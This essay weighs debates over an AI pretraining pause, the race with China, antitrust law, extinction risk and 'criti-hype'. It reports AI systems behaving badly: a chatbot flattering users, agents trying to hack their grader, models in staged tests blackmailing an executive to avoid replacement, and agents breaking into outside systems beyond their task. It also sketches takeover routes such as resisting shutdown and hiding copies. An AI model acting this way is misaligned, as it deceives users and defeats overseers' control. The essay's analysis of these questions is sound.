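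Anthropic's measures are stronger evidence of its motives than a statement would be. A company that simply wanted to get ahead would prefer to keep those 100 people improving its models, and Anthropic didn't wait for a rival to slow down first. But Anthropic was at or near the front of the race, where a company driven by fear has the least reason to hurry. The announcement also came after the share sale, so it could no longer lower the price Anthropic received.

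Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. The risk of lawsuits from Anthropic's new shareholders is another safeguard, since a listed company can be sued for misleading investors. But neither safeguard would show what Anthropic would have done in November without the delay.

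### Should the leading company set the pace?

Karpf objected to Amodei's first essay because Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf thought all of Amodei's proposals benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are large. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argued that evaluators who earn a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking, and that if the AI industry paid them as well as its own staff, they would depend on its money.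 Karpf compared the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

In his second essay, Amodei partly answers this by asking for a law that would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block both public releases and internal training. But the head of the leading company is still proposing the terms. Altman and Musk's support counts somewhat against Karpf's view, because their companies would have less reason to agree if pacing only protected Anthropic's lead. However, a trailing company loses nothing by encouraging the leader to slow down.

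Some people who want a much longer slowdown distrust Anthropic's position for a different reason. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even the best current safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them does not justify speeding up that race.

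### China as a reason to keep going

Amodei's first reason why companies shouldn't simply stop is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slowed down more, he says, developers linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them, take the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps gain the means to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. Anthropic adds, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, that the countries that lead in AI can shape its rules, and that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid helping China catch up.

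If this is right, the size of the lead limits how long a slowdown can last. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Outsiders can't fully check this because they can compare only released models, and labs in either country may be keeping better ones private.

A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. If the delay's real effect is closer to Lifland's estimate of two to three days, it would use up very little of either lead. Competition with China is therefore a weak reason to oppose a delay of this kind, but a much stronger reason to oppose stopping for years.

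Amodei's own estimates show a problem with his plan. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But if democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, and that lead is rarely more than a year, they can't gain two years unless they increase the lead, for instance by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, or persuade China to slow down too.

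Lifland draws a more radical conclusion from the same problem. The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. It recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, the project thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

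### Who benefits from talk of a race?

The argument about China also benefits the companies that make it. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote that talk of an arms race with China wins AI companies government support and protects them from regulation, because people can portray any attempt to hold them to account as a threat to the national interest. The institute says opponents of a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill used the argument. OpenAI has told the US government that letting AI companies train on copyrighted material is a matter of national security.

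Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about this language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race has begun, because it can encourage developers to neglect safety and make it harder for countries to cooperate. Their argument applies whatever the speaker's motives, so even an official who sincerely describes AI as a race could help to start one.

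In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions what it means to lead in AI. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or energy, or uses AI more widely. A drone force depends on minerals, manufacturing and trained soldiers as well as software. Bauschard thinks that an AI lead matters when it gives one side a specific ability the other can't counter, and that Amodei doesn't show how a better model would bring military domination.

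Bauschard also warns that racing could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were about to build overwhelmingly powerful AI, they might attack Taiwan or disrupt the American projects first. This is the security dilemma again, since China would see the American lead as a threat. But Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and says a lead would be decisive if it let one side launch cyberattacks on weapons and infrastructure that the other could neither detect nor stop. AI agents have already broken into real companies, so this scenario is easier to take seriously than a general claim about who is ahead.

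Rivalry with China probably did little to start the race, since OpenAI's founders and Microsoft's executives mainly feared Google. It may do more to keep the race going, because it makes governments reluctant to intervene.

The policies that companies justify by citing China are better evidence of their motives than the argument itself. A company that sincerely feared China would spend time and money protecting its models from theft, because a stolen model could quickly erase the American lead. Anthropic said this protection was one of the main purposes of its delay. Its support for restrictions on chip exports is harder to interpret, because the restrictions slow China down but also hold back the Chinese developers whose cheaper models some of Anthropic's customers have started using. Nvidia opposes many of these restrictions, but it also has a commercial reason, since it sells the chips.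 OpenAI's copyright request would save the company a lot of money but benefit national security much less directly.

### Antitrust law and verification

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work without waiting for their rivals, but only for weeks. Their leaders want any larger slowdown to include the other companies, and American antitrust law makes that difficult to arrange. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could break this law, even if its purpose is safety.

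On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business for making such an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they built their case on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue that the companies knew the legal risk and cooperated anyway, but they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

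The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they can slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

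This legal uncertainty makes the companies' motives harder to judge. If the law prevents an agreement, a company willing to slow down with its rivals looks the same as one using the law as an excuse. If Miller is right, the companies could do more together now, and their failure to do so would be better evidence of commercial ambition. They could also ask for an exemption covering only specific limits on training, with a government agency present at the talks. A company that insisted on a broader exemption would look more interested in protecting its market.

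Even a legal agreement would need verification. Evaluators would have to know how many chips each company has and what it uses them for, since a company could postpone pretraining and use the same chips for reinforcement learning. They would also need access to models the company uses internally but hasn't released, and permission to publish what they find. Anthropic's evaluators have only just started, and Anthropic invited them voluntarily.

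Evaluators inside American companies can't check what Chinese developers are doing. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline wouldn't let either country inspect the other's data centres. Until the two countries can check more of each other's work, American companies that cite China as their reason for continuing won't have to show whether they would stop if China did.

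## Are warnings of human extinction science fiction?

The case for slowing down depends partly on whether AI could cause human extinction. In July 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Axios (2026) that the idea was "complete nonsense" and that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence its AI policy. He also urged governments not to restrict AI over scenarios that haven't happened. That advice is reasonable for harms a country can survive and then regulate, but not for extinction.

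Huang dismissed the alarm again in September, two days after Jacob Coxon's warning. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that Huang can sell more chips if AI keeps growing and governments leave it alone. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang seemed to be a sincere optimist, but would be more credible if he explained why people should be less afraid. Other sceptics have tried to explain why, and their reasons differ widely.

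### The argument in five steps

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument that people could lose control of AI. Uuk, one of the seven authors, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk.

The argument starts from the difficulty of telling an AI system exactly what people want. King Midas had a similar problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Developers have seen this problem in real models. OpenAI's 2025 chatbot flattered users, and the company's agents tried to hack the program that graded them.

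Whatever its goal, an AI system would usually be more likely to reach it by staying switched on, gaining resources, becoming more capable and keeping the goal unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The argument is mainly theoretical, but researchers have seen something similar in staged tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, acting as assistants at an invented company, sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the result shows that models can behave this way, but not how often they would outside the test.

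The third step is that AI may improve very quickly once it can improve itself, as I. J. Good suggested in 1965. AI already helps to build its successors, as Amodei warned in September 2026, but nobody has yet observed the runaway growth that Good described. Improvements may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Fourth, people may notice that a system has the wrong goal and try to correct it or switch it off. The system would then have a reason to resist, because either would stop it from reaching its goal. This follows from the first two steps, and most of the direct evidence again comes from staged tests.

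The last step is that a superintelligence could foresee and defeat people's attempts to stop it. No superintelligence exists, so this claim rests on reasoning alone.

Misuse doesn't depend on most of these steps. A person supplies the harmful goal, so the danger exists even if AI has no goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system designed to find new medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

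### Do language models understand anything?

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender think the argument fails because it credits machines with abilities they don't have. In their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they wrote that language models produce fluent text but have no understanding of what it means, "let alone the ability to reason". They compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer any question with a stock phrase, and called the idea of machines going rogue and destroying humanity a "fantasy".

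However, a system can be dangerous if it is good at reaching a harmful result, whether or not it understands anything in the human sense. A chess program can beat a world champion without knowing what a king is. Hanna and Bender's objection works only if a lack of understanding also limits what the models can do. Richard Seymour's comparison with a thermostat has the same weakness, because a thermostat has no wishes but will still heat a house all night if somebody sets it wrongly.

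Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that it does. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. He explained in a lecture that to plan, an AI system needs a "world model" that predicts what will happen after an action (Brown University, 2026). He considers language models essentially a dead end, and thinks better systems will have to learn from images, video, sound and scientific data as well as text.

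That is an objection to one way of building AI. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue the alternative, so he has a commercial interest in language models failing. If he succeeds, his systems will be better at planning, but they could use that ability to pursue a wrong goal as well as a right one, so he needs further reasons to think that advanced AI will be safe.

*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports remarks LeCun made in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system couldn't suddenly appear and dominate humanity. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes. LeCun's comparison is sound if AI's early failures are small enough to learn from, which is more likely if progress is as gradual as he expects.

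The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible, and that AI companies avoid the problem by promising that their models will work it out. He calls this a "warmed-over" version of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. Not knowing how to build a superintelligence is a good reason to doubt that one will arrive soon, but a weaker reason to think that nobody will ever build one, especially since developers have often been surprised by what their own models could do.

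### Why would AI kill everyone?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the sceptics Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive. They think the word is hard to define, because people have many kinds of intelligence and a score on a set of tasks can't capture them all. This is true, but the argument for concern only requires a system that is much better than people at the things that would matter in a conflict, such as planning, persuasion, engineering and breaking into computers.

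The four researchers, one of whom works at Google, also reject the idea that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one. They point to the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants may have changed the atmosphere enough to help cause a mass extinction. Many of the animals that died were presumably more intelligent than the plants. According to the essay, one species usually destroys another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and AI isn't doing any of these to people.

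On resources, the researchers argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would understand this and try to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and robots are improving far more slowly than software.

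This is a strong argument against extinction in the next few years, since a system that killed its suppliers would soon stop working. It is weaker over a longer period. An AI system that depended on people would have a reason to keep enough of them alive, but not to obey them, and it would lose that reason once machines could do all the work. The researchers concede that a superintelligence might manipulate people into building what it needed. They would deal with this by fighting the manipulation and false information that AI already produces.

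The last objection from Richards and colleagues is that warnings about AI often use the same trick as Pascal's argument for believing in God. Pascal argued that belief was rational, however unlikely God's existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. Similarly, if extinction is treated as an infinite loss, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives an infinite loss, so extinction always seems more important than anything else. They note that societies don't reason this way about asteroids, and spend relatively little on deflecting them.

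The comparison with Pascal is a sound objection to arguments that rely on a tiny probability of extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic doesn't rely on one, because he puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. A risk that high would deserve attention even if people counted extinction as a large but finite loss. So the disagreement is about whether the probability is anywhere near 10 percent, which the comparison with Pascal can't settle.

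Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the unstated assumptions behind these fears. They recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how people and institutions use AI, since any future disaster would have to begin with that use.

Gary Marcus sees a different gap in the argument. He expects machines to become superintelligent eventually and doesn't think they are trying to take over now. But even if they were already superintelligent and trying to take over, he argues, somebody would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human being. He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but finds its account of how AI would kill everyone weak. Marcus thinks such writers underestimate people and know very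 little about how wars work.

A common reply is that nobody can predict the moves of a much better player. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing how. But the grandmaster and the beginner start with the same number of pieces, whereas an AI system would start without the armies, factories and legal authority that people already have. A grandmaster who began with only a king and a pawn might well lose. Killing everyone is also much harder than winning a war, because people live in remote places and change their behaviour when they are in danger.

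Marcus's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt confident predictions of extinction, especially by 2030. It doesn't show that extinction is impossible, since people have trouble predicting how a new technology will be used. Much remains uncertain, and each side tends to rely on its own assumptions.

### What a story's origin can show

Richards and colleagues begin their essay by calling the rise of a superintelligent AI a well-known Hollywood plotline. Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that AI companies have exploited a long history of stories about intelligent machines and the public's habit of deferring to technologists, so that people were ready to believe Coxon in September 2026.

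The warnings' resemblance to science fiction may explain why they spread, but it can't show that they are false. H. G. Wells described Martian invaders in an 1898 novel and atomic bombs in a 1914 one. Only the bombs became real, and nobody could have predicted that from the fact that both appeared in novels. Novelists also draw ideas from science, and their novels influence engineers in turn.

An idea's origin can still be a reason for caution. Vivid stories are easy to remember, and people tend to overestimate the probability of things they can easily picture. Filmmakers also need a villain and a climax, so audiences are more familiar with a sudden machine uprising than with a slow loss of control or an ordinary engineering failure. Someone who fears extinction mainly because of a film should look for better evidence.

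People often make the opposite mistake with expert alarm, treating it as proof too quickly. Coxon wrote in a post that AI's builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within days. Ball complains that journalists rarely asked why the people who build a technology should know best how it will affect humanity. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate above 10 percent was "not unreasonable", the presenter responded only with astonishment.

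People in the industry call such an estimate a "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the numbers range from 10 or 20 percent to far higher. Each number summarises a person's judgement about many uncertain steps, because there are no past cases of superintelligent machines from which to measure the risk.

People who build AI see models that the public hasn't seen, and they know how well their methods of control work. This makes Hubinger's statement that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe useful evidence. But the last step of the argument also concerns war, disease, industry and government, and training language models doesn't give anyone special knowledge of those. Marcus similarly says that Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed but less well placed to know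 whether they were right.

The experts also disagree with one another. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and LeCun differ so widely that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong about the risk. There are many alarmed experts and many calm ones, so quoting either group would not settle the question.

### Could people fix the problem themselves?

Two popular arguments accept that AI could become dangerous but put the solution in human hands. Critics had made both mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed them with explicit premises. They call one the argument from human frailty, meaning people's ordinary limits, such as ignorance, carelessness and selfishness. It runs as follows:

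1. AI can threaten human existence only if people are careless, foolish or malicious.
2. So people can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. They therefore have little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The paper questions the first premise because many research teams might each act sensibly and still create a danger together, for example when somebody combines their results. A defender of the premise could answer that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But if every disaster counts as a human failing, the premise becomes true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

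They also doubt the conclusion. Somebody may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which human failings matter most, and society can pay for both kinds of work. Some failings may be impossible to correct well enough, and a superintelligence might leave no second chance. These replies show that research on takeover could be worthwhile, but not how much money it deserves. The argument from frailty is still persuasive about what to do first, because better security and more careful testing would help against almost any danger from AI.

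The other argument is that people will have several chances to stop AI before it could destroy humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former Google CEO, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning about existential risk himself, though he was mainly worried about misuse.

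Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints. People would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get access to weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to shut it down. According to the argument, people can prevent the disaster if they can intervene at each point.

The reply is that most of these checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to turn it off. This reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, which makes it easy to imagine such a system getting past every barrier. Real barriers may be harder to get past. For instance, a copy of a large model needs many specialised chips, and their owners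 may notice that someone is using them.

The first checkpoint, before anyone builds a superintelligence, is more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. Recognising one is hard because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and their methods for examining its inner workings can give plausible but misleading explanations. Agreement is also hard, and Swoboda and colleagues cite the labs' refusal to pause in 2023 as an example. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down briefly in 2026, but that weakens the example only a little.

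### What 2025 and 2026 changed

Some sceptical claims no longer hold. Hanna and Bender objected to OpenAI's claim that its models could solve problems absent from their training data, because OpenAI wouldn't let anyone inspect the data. In 2026 AI solved major open problems in mathematics. The training data can't have contained proofs that nobody had found, and mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how the model was trained. Whatever the models lack, they can produce new and correct chains of reasoning, so the comparison with a Magic 8 Ball is now inaccurate.

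LeCun has adjusted his position accordingly. In Seoul he said that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is important here because programming is the main skill AI would need to improve itself. In both fields a computer can often check answers automatically, so a model can practise millions of times. Running a factory or fighting a war provides much less of this feedback, and LeCun may still be right that language models will do badly there.

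The second change was that AI models broke into real systems during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Its testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic still judged that Claude had behaved badly, because the model had discounted evidence that the systems were real. The company found no attempt to hide what had happened and agreed to give METR access to records and employees for an independent investigation.

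LeCun was unmoved by the incidents. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he blamed them on poor oversight and badly designed test environments, called them "totally preventable", and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Security experts interviewed by Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* also thought the incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

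LeCun is probably right that better-designed environments would have prevented these break-ins. But nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and Amodei wrote that some of the agents' targets had nothing to do with the task. If the agents were following instructions, those instructions allowed something that the people who wrote them didn't want. This is the King Midas problem, so LeCun's explanation supports the first step of the argument for concern, even though he rejects the conclusion.

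The incidents also count against the more relaxed versions of the checkpoints argument. Pinker and Schmidt imagined people deciding what to build and when to turn it off, but in these cases nobody decided to let the models into other organisations' systems. The barrier failed because of an ordinary mistake, at companies that employ many people to guard against such mistakes. But people did discover what had happened, and the damage in OpenAI's case was small. The companies could then investigate and improve their tests, which is how LeCun expects AI to become safer.

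Much of the argument remains untested. The break-ins show that models can do harmful things nobody intended, and that they are good enough at hacking for this to matter. They don't show that any model has a lasting goal of its own or would resist being shut down outside a staged test. They are even weaker evidence that AI could survive without human workers or kill people who were trying to stop it. By the end of 2026, anyone who thought in 2023 that AI could never act harmfully on its own should have changed their mind, but there has been much less new reason to believe that it could cause extinction.

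### Why experts disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found in *Why They Disagree* that differences in values explain little of the dispute about existential risk, though it can look like a clash between people who care about the distant future and people who care about the present. They analysed transcripts of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. Using language models, they extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

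The researchers paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from different speakers and looked for the points where they conflicted. They then separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled something more basic. If people disagreed equally about everything they mentioned, each kind of premise would cause disagreement in proportion to how often it appeared. It didn't:

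| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people will develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and modifying themselves, and argues that humanity would have no second chance after a fatal mistake.

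The study has limits. Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and they may argue differently in public than in private. The language models included Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and both companies are parties to the dispute. However, two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months. The experts hardly moved closer to agreement, but the project likewise traced their differences mainly to forecasts and ideas about causes.

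Small differences of this kind can produce very different estimates because the argument for loss of control has several steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives each of five steps an 80 percent chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are right is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. At 60 percent for each step it is about 8 percent, and at 40 percent it is about 1 percent. Someone who chooses 80 percent and someone who chooses 40 percent are both uncertain about every step, but their conclusions differ by a factor of more than 30. The calculation covers only loss of control, so misuse would add to the total risk.

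Researchers could narrow some of these differences by measuring how quickly AI improves, how often models resist correction in realistic tests, and how much of the economy can run without people. The disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy about second chances is harder to resolve, because every failure that people survive fits LeCun's view that they can learn from mistakes but doesn't rule out a later one that kills everyone.

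## Do warnings of catastrophe work as advertising?

Some critics of the AI companies say that warnings about AI advertise it, because people will pay more for a technology they think could end civilisation. This argument doesn't depend on who is right about extinction. Some of these critics add that the companies issue the warnings to advertise their technology.

### Whom did "criti-hype" first criticise?

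Lee Vinsel introduced the word in his February 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin. Vinsel's main targets were academics and other critics outside the companies. Alarm could bring these critics readers and research grants, but they weren't selling the technology and helped the companies by accident.

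The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow almost immediately extended the term to people who build AI, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. In his newsletter, Pluralistic (2021), he wrote that technologists who confess to being evil geniuses are mainly claiming to be geniuses. One of his examples was AI scientists who said their work would soon cause mass unemployment. Doctorow thought this apparent confession exaggerated what their AI could do.

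*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists critics who had accused Elon Musk of warning about AI to increase sales. It replies that these critics ignore how competition makes AI development hard to stop, so someone can keep building AI and still have good reason to voice concerns.

When critics used Vinsel's term in the 2023 debate over the pause letter, they still applied it mostly to people outside the AI companies. Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* used it for the newspapers and broadcasters that repeated the letter's dramatic claims. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quoted Vinsel calling the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the campaigner Tristan Harris "two of the worst thinkers on new technologies" after they wrote of AI's "godlike powers". Vice's *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's idea, came closer to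 accusing the industry by remarking that people talk of ruin "when they're selling something".

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) uses the word in its original sense. It criticises campaigners who worry about a mythical, all-powerful AI when the systems on sale often don't work. By September 2026, however, Seymour was applying the word to the Anthropic employees Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger.

An executive who warns about AI may benefit directly from the warning, so people naturally ask about the executive's motives. Vinsel's essay doesn't help much with that question, because most of the people it criticised were outside critics with no product to sell, whose mistake of repeating a company's boasts benefited the company.

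### How danger could become value

Warnings of catastrophe supposedly work as advertising because a machine powerful enough to kill everyone must also be able to do a great deal of valuable work. Customers will therefore want to use it, and investors will pay for a share of the profits. As Serazio puts it, if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". He adds that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, or investors would have no reason to give them so much money.

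Doctorow described the same mechanism in advertising. Google and Facebook charge high prices for advertisements because they claim to be unusually good at influencing people. In April 2022 Barack Obama gave a speech blaming their algorithms for the spread of conspiracy theories. Doctorow replied in Pluralistic that Google could use the speech to sell advertisements, since a system that can change people's politics can presumably sell them toys. He also thought this power was mostly imaginary. When Facebook tried to get 61 million users to vote, about 280,000 more of them voted, fewer than one in 200.

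In Doctorow's example, critics fear the same thing that advertisers want to buy. Some dangers of AI are similar. A model that can break into computer networks is useful to a company that wants to find the weaknesses in its own. Loss of control is different because it means that a model does things nobody asked it to do, which is a defect in an office assistant. An extinction warning therefore implies both that AI is powerful and that it may be unreliable, and a customer could respond to either.

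Warnings could also help sales by making AI seem like a necessary defence. Peck (2026) explains in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that if other people's AI is dangerous, companies and governments may feel they have to buy their own for protection. Warnings could also make a particular company look trustworthy. Katch, in *Capitalist Unrealism*, describes Anthropic's image as an ethical alternative as a "wildly successful branding campaign" that consists mainly of dire warnings from Dario Amodei. Such branding can work on customers who don't believe that AI could kill everyone, as long as they believe that a company so worried about safety will be careful.

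The critics disagree about the motives behind the warnings. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Jones (2026) calls them "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". Marx writes that the industry wants people to believe AI could destroy the world "so it can fill its pockets". Serazio claims only that the warnings help to sell AI, intentionally or not, and Seymour doesn't doubt that the insiders believe them.

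Showing that people issue warnings to sell AI would require evidence of their intentions, such as a marketing plan or a private message in which an executive admits to not being worried. The emails from Musk's lawsuit suggest the opposite, because OpenAI's founders also expressed fear in private, though mainly about who would control AI.

Serazio's claim requires evidence that the warnings raised sales or investment above what they would otherwise have been. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". If that is true, it answers Jones and Marx but not Serazio, whose claim doesn't depend on intentions.

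Serazio's own research gives some reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The commercials show AI organising book clubs and helping with children's fan letters. If fear of extinction sold AI to ordinary customers, one might expect some of it in the commercials. A critic could answer that the warnings are aimed at investors and large organisations, and that companies needn't pay to spread them because news organisations repeat them for free.

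### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in a similar style, but released only a small version. OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others, and called its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Anima Anandkumar, an AI researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, complained that OpenAI was hyping the model, spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work.

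OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two graduate students had built their own model of the same size, and OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The full model was evidently less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. But OpenAI had presented the danger as a possibility, and people did use more capable models for spam and fake news a few years later. Its worry was premature, but that doesn't show it was insincere.

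The timing fits the advertising theory. OpenAI announced its for-profit company less than four weeks after GPT-2, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July. But in the public parts of an email about OpenAI the month before, Microsoft's Kevin Scott worried about Google's lead in language models, not about any danger to humanity. Publicity about GPT-2 may still have helped OpenAI get noticed.

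### Claude Mythos Preview

Amodei, who had worked on GPT-2, restricted a model again seven years later. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that it would not release the model to the public. The company gave access to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations responsible for widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It also promised them up to $100 million worth of free use.

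This is the best case for the advertising theory. Anthropic was telling some of the world's largest companies that a new danger existed and that its model could protect them from it. As in Doctorow's example, the dangerous ability was also the useful one, so a warning about it would inevitably also describe the product.

However, outsiders could test Anthropic's claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute did so that month and found that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a simulated company network the institute had built, though the network was small and weakly defended. A warning that this kind of test supports isn't hype, even if it attracts customers. The test was about hacking, so it gives much less support to Anthropic's warnings about extinction.

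Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone it excluded, though this may have cost it little if it didn't have enough chips to serve them. Restricting a model also makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on its answers. Anthropic could have had these commercial reasons as well as a sincere concern about security, and nothing public shows how much each mattered.

### Extinction in a prospectus

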